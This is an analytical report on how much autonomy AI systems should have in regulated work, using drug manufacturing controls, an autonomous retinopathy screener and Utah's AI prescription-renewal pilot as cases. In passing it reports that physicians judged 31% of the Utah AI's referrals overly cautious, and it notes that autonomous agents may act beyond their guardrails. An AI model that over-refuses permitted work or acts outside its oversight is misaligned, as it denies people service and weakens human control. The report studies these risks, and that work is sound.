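Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined limits. They reviewed research, products and marketing, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They expect some benefits to grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But errors can compound over several steps, and an agent with access to more systems can do more damage. A fully autonomous agent can also create processes that its developers did not foresee and that existing guardrails may not cover. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

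The argument is based on an analysis of how such systems work, not on measurements of how often harm occurs at each level. It is most convincing on security, because developers can block whole classes of action in advance if they decide which code an agent can run, but they lose much of that protection when the agent can write new code.

Their historical example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. In 1980, US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Human judgement mattered, but so did independent evidence. A quality officer who sees only the documents an agent has selected has no independent evidence to check them against.

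One reply is that human involvement sometimes makes results worse. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of their highest level of autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it could be justified if the information is too complex for the user to follow, or if the agent works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot always use closed environments when a system has to act directly in the world.

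Evidence is mixed on whether involving a person improves performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems for web browsing and similar computer work in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on decision tasks and found that when the AI system was better than the person, the two together often did worse than the system alone. The accuracy argument for keeping a person involved therefore depends on the task and on how good the agent is.

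One argument for delegating more to agents comes from the debate over whether websites may block them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who are entitled to use a website should normally be able to do so through an authenticated agent, because the agent is exercising a right its user already has. This reasoning works well for comparing prices or cancelling a subscription, but it applies poorly to a pharmaceutical plant, where the right to approve a record belongs to a trained individual who cannot hand it to software.

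The semi-autonomous systems that Mitchell and colleagues recommend also pose a difficulty. In a later paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the mental abilities people need to oversee it. They still want human oversight, but no longer treat keeping a person in the loop as a simple solution. They call for interfaces and working practices that help overseers exercise judgement and keep their skills.

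*Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But agents that write and run code are already in use, and Luo and Leon-Garcia cite one that worked on a programming task for 25 hours. Many such agents run within limits that their developers set, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how strictly one reads "beyond predefined constraints" in the definition of full autonomy.

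A medicine plant could easily accept the ban, because an agent doesn't need to write its own code to classify deviations. The plant would still have to decide whether an agent with a fixed set of tools may enter "minor" in the record without approval. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, that agent is only semi-autonomous, even if no person ever looks at the case.

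## Systems allowed to act without review of each case

Some systems in regulated work already act without approval, as an agent would if it entered "minor" in the record without anyone checking. Drug plants run equipment that corrects itself, and since 2018 US clinics have been able to use software that diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Utah has agreed in principle to let an AI system renew prescriptions. In each case a regulator accepted other evidence in place of a person's check, and some of that evidence is much better than the rest.

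### Control loops on a tablet line

In closed-loop control, a system measures a process, compares the result with a target and corrects the difference itself. Suppose a plant makes 400 mg tablets that each contain 100 mg of drug, so the powder should be 25% drug. On a continuous line, where powder flows through without stopping, the loop works like this:

1. One feeder drops 5 kg of drug an hour into a mixer, and another drops 15 kg of filler.
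2. A sensor shines near-infrared light on the mixed powder, and a statistical model converts the reflected light into a drug concentration.
3. The drug feeder slows to 4.8 kg an hour, and the concentration falls to 24.2%.
4. The controller speeds the feeder up until the reading is back at 25%.
5. If the reading leaves the approved range, a gate diverts the powder to waste until all the affected material has passed.
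6. The system logs every reading, adjustment and diversion.

These corrections come too fast for anyone to approve one by one. Before the line is approved, the plant disturbs it on purpose and shows that the loop recovers or the gate closes. The international guideline ICH Q13 (2022) covers such lines. In 2015 the FDA approved Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug that Vertex makes on one.

The controller can't correct an error in its own sensor, so a plant needs a second measurement that doesn't depend on that sensor. If the sensor reads one percentage point too high, the controller will hold the reading at 25% while the powder contains 24%, and every tablet will contain 4 mg too little of the drug. The log will look normal, but the feeder's scales will record about 4.74 kg of drug an hour instead of 5.

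### Release without the usual final test

Real-time release testing goes further and uses such process data in place of a laboratory test on the finished product. The manufacturer first identifies which production measurements determine the property the final test would measure. It then compares predictions from those measurements with laboratory results over many batches, and the regulator approves the method as part of the medicine's registration. After that, software calculates the result for each batch. For example, if the powder is 24.9% drug and a tablet weighs 402 mg, the tablet contains about 100.1 mg of the drug.

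The oldest version, parametric release, shows why process data can be better evidence than a test. For a large batch of injections, the usual sterility test uses 20 containers. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, the chance that the sample includes a contaminated one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If 0.1% is contaminated, the chance is 2%. Records of temperature and time from a validated steriliser cover every container in the load. The EU guide's Annex 17 (2018) allows parametric release only for products sterilised in their sealed final container, so a plant that fills sterile vials in a clean room but does not sterilise them after sealing still needs the test.

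Annex 17 also bars a plant from running the old laboratory test in the hope of a pass when the real-time result fails. The plant must investigate the failure. If the sensor breaks down, the plant handles the event as a deviation and switches to an alternative that the regulator has already approved.

Neither technique releases a batch. The guideline ICH Q8 states that real-time release testing can replace end-product testing but not the review that GMP requires before release. In the United States the quality unit still reviews the records, and in the EU the Qualified Person still certifies the batch, but the file now contains a calculated result instead of a laboratory result. These precedents are good support for letting software perform a measurement or a test alone, but weak support for letting it decide how serious a deviation is, because people have continued to make that decision.

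### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels, which can cause blindness if untreated. Many people with diabetes miss the regular eye examination that would find it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first AI device that gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A member of staff photographs both eyes. The software either reports more than mild retinopathy and advises referral to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

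*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software beforehand. Ordinary clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs, as they would in real use. The software's results were checked against those of an independent reading centre in Wisconsin, which graded better images of the same eyes taken by professional photographers.

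The trial had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people with both a software result and a reference grade, the software detected 173 of 198 cases (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 people without the condition (89.5%). Adjusted for the trial's recruitment of extra high-risk patients, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. The software met both targets, although the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 82%, so the true rate could be below the target.

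The software missed one case in eight. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination at all, which makes that miss rate easier to defend than if they would all have seen a specialist. The FDA also restricted the device to the people for whom a miss is least dangerous. They must be 22 or older, with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and they can't be pregnant, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy. The device doesn't look for other eye diseases that a specialist might notice.

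The system's later record is mixed. Verbraak and colleagues (2019) tested a European version in Dutch primary care and found a sensitivity of 79.4% for more than mild retinopathy. This was clearly lower than in the US trial, though the system caught every case that threatened sight. The strongest evidence of benefit is for access to eye examinations. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either the AI examination at their clinic or a referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. The participants were aged 8 to 21, below the FDA's minimum age for the system, and the trial measured whether they completed an examination, not whether it protected their sight.

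Monitoring is the weakest part of the arrangement. Device makers must report serious injuries they learn of, but a patient who gets a false negative goes home reassured, and nobody might connect a later loss of sight with the test.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot began with much less evidence. A state programme can temporarily waive rules so that companies can try out AI. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a telehealth company, would be the first to let AI legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. Renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

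The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start or change a treatment. Its list of about 190 drugs includes blood-pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives, and excludes controlled substances and injectables.

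A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The system checks a national database of pharmacy records for a newer prescription, then asks about the reason for the drug, its effect, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. Complex or contradictory cases go to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also demand that a physician handle the case.

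Physicians' involvement shrinks in three phases:

- **Phase one:** they review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- **Phase three:** they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ on the first threshold. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying a Politico report, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. A threshold of 250 patients across all 190 drugs would instead average barely more than one patient per drug. Even 250 patients without a serious error would rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.2%.

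The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Utah officials will decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, whereas the retinopathy trial had targets fixed in advance.

Phase three would also be slow to find rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system issues 10,000. If physicians review a random 5%, there is a 60% chance that they see none of the ten dangerous ones.

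**Evidence before launch.** The company's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. It did not test renewals, so it did not show that the AI can tell whether a five-year-old prescription is still right for a patient.

Utah published five months of data from its AI prescribing pilot in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who found 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

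Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed recommendations, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. This number makes the system look better than it should, because a second opinion on only the disagreements can raise the approval rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask an important question, they might not have noticed.

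The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, in which a physician approved every renewal, so its results are not direct evidence about an AI that acts alone.

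In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after launch, and they argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still reviewing every case and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This answers the board's objection for phase one but not for phase three.

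*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, points to another drawback. Physicians use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a visit, where they may find other problems, and automated renewal could remove that opportunity. The commentary also criticised the lack of any independent evaluation, and the state has since begun one.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the most careful account of the risk. It explains that a pharmacy database shows what a patient collected, while a medical record can show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. It concedes that this difference matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It also defends the pilot on the grounds that Utah's pharmacists may already give emergency refills from dispensing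 records alone, and that busy clinics approve many requests with little individual review. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video consultation, but did not require either.

The memorandum describes the list as free of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also calls for current laboratory values before the system releases certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The list was evidently less safe than the office had assumed, and outside critics, including members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards, helped to show this. A later presentation, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reports that one drug has been removed.

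**Insurance.** Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The agreement does not require insurance. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state asked the company to drop these terms for renewals and later reported that the company had updated them.

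The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The best argument for the pilot is that waiting can harm patients. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking her blood-pressure tablets, and the memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year linked to medicines not taken as prescribed. Doctronic attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty obtaining a prescription, and that includes people who can't afford the drug. If automatic renewal prevents even a small part of this harm, it could save more people than it harms, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

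### London's argument for accuracy over explanation

None of the doctors or patients who use the retinopathy test can follow how it reaches a result. The philosopher Alex John London defends such use in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium's is still uncertain.
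2. Plausible explanations in medicine are often wrong, and treatments based on them have harmed patients.
3. What justifies a treatment is therefore good evidence that it works for a defined purpose, whether or not anyone can explain it.
4. The same standard should apply to AI. Requiring an explanation could exclude the more accurate system, and could tempt doctors to mistake its correlations for causes.
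5. So an opaque system may be used for a task if rigorous testing has shown that it is accurate and reliable at that task.

Flecainide, the drug Utah wants off its list, is a good example for the second premise. It suppresses extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign after a heart attack, and this persuaded doctors that it would prevent deaths. But in a large trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

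Cynthia Rudin disputes the fourth premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that on structured data with meaningful fields, models that people can read are often as accurate as opaque ones. If so, a plant that classifies deviations from a form with 20 fields has little reason to use an opaque model. The premise is much more likely to hold for photographs of eyes or vials.

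Another objection is that a trial may not match later use. The Dutch result for IDx-DR is a mild example. In a 2021 comparison by Lee and colleagues, seven retinopathy algorithms from other companies had sensitivities between 51% and 86% on images from US veterans, even though several were already in clinical use. London's conclusion partly allows for this, because it applies only to the task and setting tested. In practice, those limits are hard to maintain. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote the commentary on Utah, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the 91% agreement rate will have been measured on an earlier version.

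Trials also miss rare failures. If a system fails badly in one case in 5,000, a trial of 900 people has only a 16% chance of including such a case. Drug trials have the same problem, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. But a drug's rare side effect usually shows up in a patient's body, while the effects of a wrong renewal or a missed retinopathy can be mistaken for the ordinary course of the disease. Heat maps and other explanations can sometimes expose a fault that the test cases miss.

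The hardest objection for a medicine plant is that it must investigate errors. It has to find every other batch with the same fault, which requires some idea of the cause. London's aspirin comparison is less helpful here, since a doctor who stops giving one patient a drug whose workings are unexplained has no duty to find every other patient with the same hidden trait. But the plant doesn't need a full account of how the model works. If a camera passed a cracked vial, staff can photograph the vial again under different light, run stored images of similar vials through the model, and compare results by glass supplier. These tests may be enough to show that the camera misses cracks near the neck in one supplier's glass, which would tell staff which batches to recall.

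### Doing without an explanation, but keeping the record

All of those steps need stored images, settings and the exact model version. London argues that a system need not explain its output if its accuracy is proven. The system must still record its output, because that proof depends on records.

The accepted systems support this. The tablet line logs each adjustment. If a clinic keeps the retinal photographs, a specialist can regrade them years later without knowing anything about the network that read them. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point for review, but it exempts the AI from human telehealth providers' duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. The company and the state may therefore be able to reconstruct how a harmful renewal happened even if the patient's next doctor can't.

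### What the accepted cases share

Where regulators have let systems act without review of each case, four conditions recur: the task is narrow, someone can measure whether the result was right, there is a defined fallback, and checks continue after approval. The table also includes Utah's pilot, which is permitted to move towards autonomy, and an LLM agent that chooses its own steps when investigating deviations.

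| System | Task | How an error comes to light | Fallback | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet control loop | Hold one concentration | Laboratory assay | Divert the powder | Calibration, scales, sampled tablets |
| Real-time release test | Predict one test result | Comparison with the old test | Approved alternative method | Repeated comparisons, trends |
| Retinopathy test | Detect one disease | Specialist's grading | Retake the images or refer | Injury reports, later studies |
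| Utah renewals | Renew about 190 drugs | Physician's opinion; harm may take months to appear | Physician | Monthly reports, 5–10% sample in phase three |
| Free-ranging deviation agent | Any deviation, by any route | Another expert's opinion, if anyone asks | Depends on the agent noticing a problem | No established method |

The conditions support one another. A narrow task makes it possible to collect enough test cases, and a measurable result makes monitoring useful. A fallback is reliable only if its trigger is simple, such as a reading outside a range or a blurred photograph. Utah's fallback is less reliable because the AI has to identify complex cases using only what the patient thinks to mention.

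### Whether general-purpose agents qualify

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that where regulators accept full autonomy in physical systems such as self-driving vehicles, they tend to rely on testing and certification for one specific activity. This approach does not suit general-purpose agents as a class, because they choose their own means and can recruit other agents. Their behaviour may also shift as interactions accumulate, which the paper calls "runtime behavioural drift". A certificate based on last year's test cases would then no longer cover how the agent works.

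One response is to license AI more the way states license doctors, who also have broad skills and choose their own methods. Utah lists this among its long-term ideas, with training that the FDA would evaluate, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and enforcement afterwards. Licensing suits general-purpose systems better than a separate trial for every task. But a medical licensing exam works because people who pass it tend to be competent at related work that it didn't cover. Nobody has shown that the same is true of LLMs, and Doctronic assumed it was when it used urgent-care results to support prescription renewals.

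For a medicine plant, it is more practical to decide whether each task needs case-by-case review than to decide this for the agent as a whole. Comparing a typed weight with the balance's data file meets all four conditions. There is one right answer, a mismatch goes to the operator, and staff can recheck a sample every month. A plant could reasonably let software clear matching entries without human review, provided that a person still checks the equipment as the US rules require. Either an LLM or ten lines of ordinary code could do the comparison, but the ordinary code would be easier to defend.

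Classifying deviations meets only some of the four conditions. The plant can restrict the output to three classes and send doubtful cases to an officer, but it lacks an objective right answer and enough critical cases for a test. Some deviations might still qualify, such as brief pressure alarms in a washing area, if there are hundreds of past cases, experts agree on nearly all of them, and a fixed rule prevents the agent from handling any event in a sterile room. Open-ended investigation of a failed batch meets none of the conditions. An agent can help with it, but the plant would have no evidence to justify replacing the person who decides what went wrong.

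## How the choice changes staffing and skills

When a plant decides which tasks software may do alone, it also decides how many people it needs and what they do. Many of them now review batches. *Autonomous Batch Disposition*, Kar's post on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering association ISPE, describes a typical review in which quality, manufacturing and supply chain staff and the Qualified Person may all have to search separate computer systems for evidence about one batch.

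### What each arrangement saves

Suppose a plant produces 1,000 batch records a year and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes 500 hours. If the AI document checker reads them first and a person spends ten minutes on each of its outputs, the person's review takes about 167 hours. If the person reviews only a random 20% of the outputs, it takes about 33 hours.

These figures leave out the work of testing and monitoring the checker. To show that it misses at most 1% of discrepancies, the plant must test it on 299 records that each have a known discrepancy, and it must catch every one, by the same calculation as for vials. If two experts each spend 30 minutes per record confirming the discrepancy, this takes 299 hours. Monitoring, change control and investigating false alarms could easily take another 100, so the table adds 400 hours for the first year.

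| Arrangement | Reading, 1,000 records | With 400 hours of extra work | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads every record | 500 hours | 500 hours (no AI to test) | Nothing |
| A person checks every AI output | 167 hours | 567 hours | A full human reading of each record |
| A person checks 20% of AI outputs | 33 hours | 433 hours | Any human look at 800 records |

At this volume, checking every output takes more time than reading the records without AI. Checking every output saves time only above 1,200 records a year, and sampling only above about 860. At 10,000 records, if the extra work stays the same, reading without AI takes 5,000 hours, checking every output takes 2,067, and sampling takes 733. At 1,600 working hours per person a year, that is about three people, one and a third, and half of one. Reviewers also do less reading, while the plant's most experienced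 staff spend weeks labelling test records.

The ten-minute check is enough to confirm the entries that the checker flagged, but hardly enough to find one it missed. Sampling offers even less protection. If the checker misses a serious discrepancy in ten of the 1,000 records, the sample will include two of those records on average, with an 11% chance of including none. Sampling is therefore useful for measuring how well the checker performs, but it doesn't protect each batch. In the United States, it also can't be the last check, because the quality unit must review every batch's production records before release.

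The safest way to save time is to reduce how long people spend searching. If they spend ten of the 30 minutes opening systems and copying numbers, software that fetches a fixed list of documents would save 167 hours a year, and the reviewer would still read everything.

### Replacing one of two reviewers

Silky Sandhu describes a batch-document platform in which AI extraction and rule-based checks replaced the first of two human reviewers. A person still does the second review. The account is self-reported and appeared in a promotional profile, so it illustrates the arrangement but is poor evidence that the platform catches as much as the reviewer it replaced.

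The consultancy A&M gives a comparable account of a project for a large pharmaceutical company. Before A&M built an AI tool for the job, six people in the client's quality department had to review scanned documents by hand. The documents varied in quality and were often hundreds of pages long. A&M is also describing its own work, but its account suggests that 30 minutes per record is optimistic for some documents, since that would leave nine seconds per page for a 200-page record.

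If two reviewers each spend 30 minutes on a record, replacing one with software cuts the work on 1,000 records from 1,000 hours to 500. The effect on safety depends on how carefully the remaining reviewer checks. Suppose each reviewer missed 20% of discrepancies, independently of the other, so that 4% got past both. If the software misses 10% and the remaining reviewer still misses only 20% of those, 2% get through. If automation bias leads her to miss half of what the software missed, 5% get through, and the plant is slightly less safe than it was with two reviewers.

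### Work that automation adds

Some of the new work needs people who know the process well. Under the PIC/S draft of Annex 22, a process expert should be responsible for defining the acceptance criteria, and the plant should approve them before testing begins. A data scientist can calculate how often a camera misses a cracked vial, but someone who understands sterile filling has to decide what miss rate is acceptable. The draft also calls for quality staff, IT staff, data scientists and any consultants to work closely together from the choice of algorithm through routine operation. Buying a finished model saves less of this work than a plant might hope, because the plant should still review the documentation of how the supplier trained and tested the model.

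Under Section 6.5 of the draft, people who have had access to a model's test data should take no part in its training or validation. ("Validation" here has its machine-learning meaning of tuning a model during development.) An expert who remembers an unusual crack in a vial from the test set might suggest adding more images of such cracks to the training data. The model would then do better on the test than on new vials, even though she never meant to cheat.

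A small plant could quickly run out of experts who have not seen the test data. Suppose three people there know vial defects well, and two of them label the test vials. Only the third can then advise the developers freely. If the model fails and he looks at the test images to find out why, all three have seen the test data. Under the draft's "4-eyes principle", an organisation that cannot keep people apart can let someone who may have seen the test data work on training if paired with a colleague who has not. This roughly doubles the hours, and it works only if the colleague knows enough about vials to notice when a suggestion comes from the test set.

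Monitoring reviewers is also new work. Draft Annex 22 requires it only for models that the firm has tested less, though it would be wise for fully tested models too. ECA's *What Requirements does the new Annex 22 place regarding Personnel?* summarises the duty as if it covered all employees who make decisions with AI support.

Drapeau goes further and argues that a reviewer should not count as qualified merely because she has had AI training. He ties her qualification to five things at once:

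Person × Agent × Version × Use Case × Authority Envelope

A change in any of the five may require her to qualify again. If the agent's permissions change, for example, she may have to learn to stop an action before it takes effect, not just to correct a text.

Drapeau's formula is sound in principle but takes too much time if a plant applies it to every update. Suppose four reviewers use one tool, the vendor releases a new version each quarter, and a qualification test consists of 30 prepared cases at ten minutes each. The 16 tests a year would take 80 hours, about a quarter of the 333 hours of reading that the ten-minute check saves on 1,000 records. A plant could reserve the full test for changes in permissions or use, and give reviewers a shorter one after a software update unless the new version makes different kinds of mistakes.

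### Whether people lose the skill

A reviewer who mostly confirms software's answers gets less practice at finding errors. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of how lung specialists perceive this risk, defines deskilling as a decline in clinicians' existing skills caused by automation reducing their independent practice. Direct evidence of deskilling is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found such evidence in only one study of clinicians.

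That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and it was switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

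Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI had contributed to it.

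The study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 of the relevant colonoscopies after AI was introduced, with and without its help, compared with 795 before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Most of the fall also came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped by 15 points, compared with only 3 among the 14 men. The study does not explain this difference.

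Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before the tool arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. AI usually raises the rate, so either the doctors had lost enough skill to outweigh the tool's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would be another reason to doubt the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call for randomised crossover trials. Their result gives a plant reason to measure its own staff's skills, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much skill they will lose.

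### When AI helps and when it teaches

A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

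| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the tool. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last after they removed the AI, but could not show that it did, so the trial doesn't demonstrate that the tool taught beginners to do the job alone. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss either. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

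Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may disappear once people work unaided again. The Polish situation is more relevant to a medicine plant, because staff facing an outage would have been using the tool the day before.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas learned faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors improve for many reasons over three years, which makes it hard to tell what the AI contributed.

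Inspecting vials is fairly similar to colonoscopy, since both involve looking for something small that is usually absent. Classifying deviations depends more on judgement, which may fade faster than perception or manual skill. In a 2014 flight-simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots could still control the aircraft by hand but had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as tracking their position and recognising failed instruments.

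A plant can track how well its inspectors detect defects with little extra work, because it already qualifies them on vials with known defects. It would test them before the camera arrives and again every six months. If inspectors initially catch 85% of one type of defect, about 250 inspections of defective vials per round would give the plant an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, assuming the inspections are independent. With ten inspectors, each would inspect 25 defective vials per round.

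AI can take over tasks such as copying batch numbers between systems without affecting staff's skills, because this work doesn't make anyone better at judging deviations. A plant could also train new reviewers by having them read a record before they see the AI's flags, then compare their own findings with the flags. They would get immediate feedback but would still spend the full 30 minutes on each record.

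### Who can take over

Under Annex 11, firms are already expected to have a tested plan, such as a manual alternative, for breakdowns of computer systems that support critical processes. Draft Annex 22, the AI annex that would supplement it, has no section on who should be able to do an AI model's work by hand.

Suppose the plant with 10,000 records a year checks a 20% sample and has kept one reviewer. About 40 records arrive each working day, and she spends 80 minutes checking eight of them. If the AI fails for two weeks, she has to read all 40. At 30 minutes each, she can read 14 a day, so 260 records are waiting when the two weeks end. Reading those would take her 130 hours, or nearly four weeks. The plant can hold the batches until she has caught up, which is safe but could leave hospitals short of a medicine. It can also borrow reviewers from another site, unless that site uses the same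 AI and has the same outage.

Wrong answers are harder to notice than an outage. If the AI keeps running but starts to underrate deviations, as the tool at the packaging site did, somebody has to recognise the errors before anyone can take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial process control. Automation leaves operators to handle the rare situations that its designers could not automate, and takes away the routine practice that would have prepared them.

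Keeping people in practice takes fairly little time. According to The Decoder, experts responding to the Polish study recommended regular work without AI, along with training and performance monitoring. Having people read a random 5% of the plant's 10,000 records without seeing the AI's output would take 250 hours a year, while sampling saves more than 4,000 hours even after testing and monitoring. This practice would keep a few people competent, but the plant would still have too few of them to solve the backlog.

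Retiring experts are harder to replace when software has taken over the work that trained them. Today's experts learned to judge records by reading thousands of them, often ones with nothing wrong. If beginners used to do the first of two reviews, giving that review to software removes the job in which they would have learned to do the second. The plant may not notice for years, because its existing experts can still set acceptance criteria, label test data and investigate failures. When they leave, the plant will need new experts to do this work, even if the AI never breaks down.

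## Who answers for a decision an AI took part in

Some people at a plant must answer for its decisions, however few it keeps. GMP determines who they are by assigning authority as well as work. Drapeau points out that an operator may know exactly why a batch is bad and still have no power to reject it. An AI agent can take over much of an investigator's or reviewer's work, but current rules don't let it take over their authority, so people end up answering for steps they didn't perform.

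### Who holds the authority

In the United States, § 211.22 in the eCFR gives a drug manufacturer's quality unit the authority to approve or reject products, including those another company makes under contract, so a firm can't outsource the decision along with the work. The rule assigns this authority to a department rather than a person and requires the firm to put the department's responsibilities in writing. A plant that uses AI could specify in that document who may clear which outputs.

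In EU law, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) makes an individual, the Qualified Person, responsible for ensuring that each batch of a medicine complies with national law and with the marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell it. The directive also lets member states suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, which may be long before anyone has established fault.

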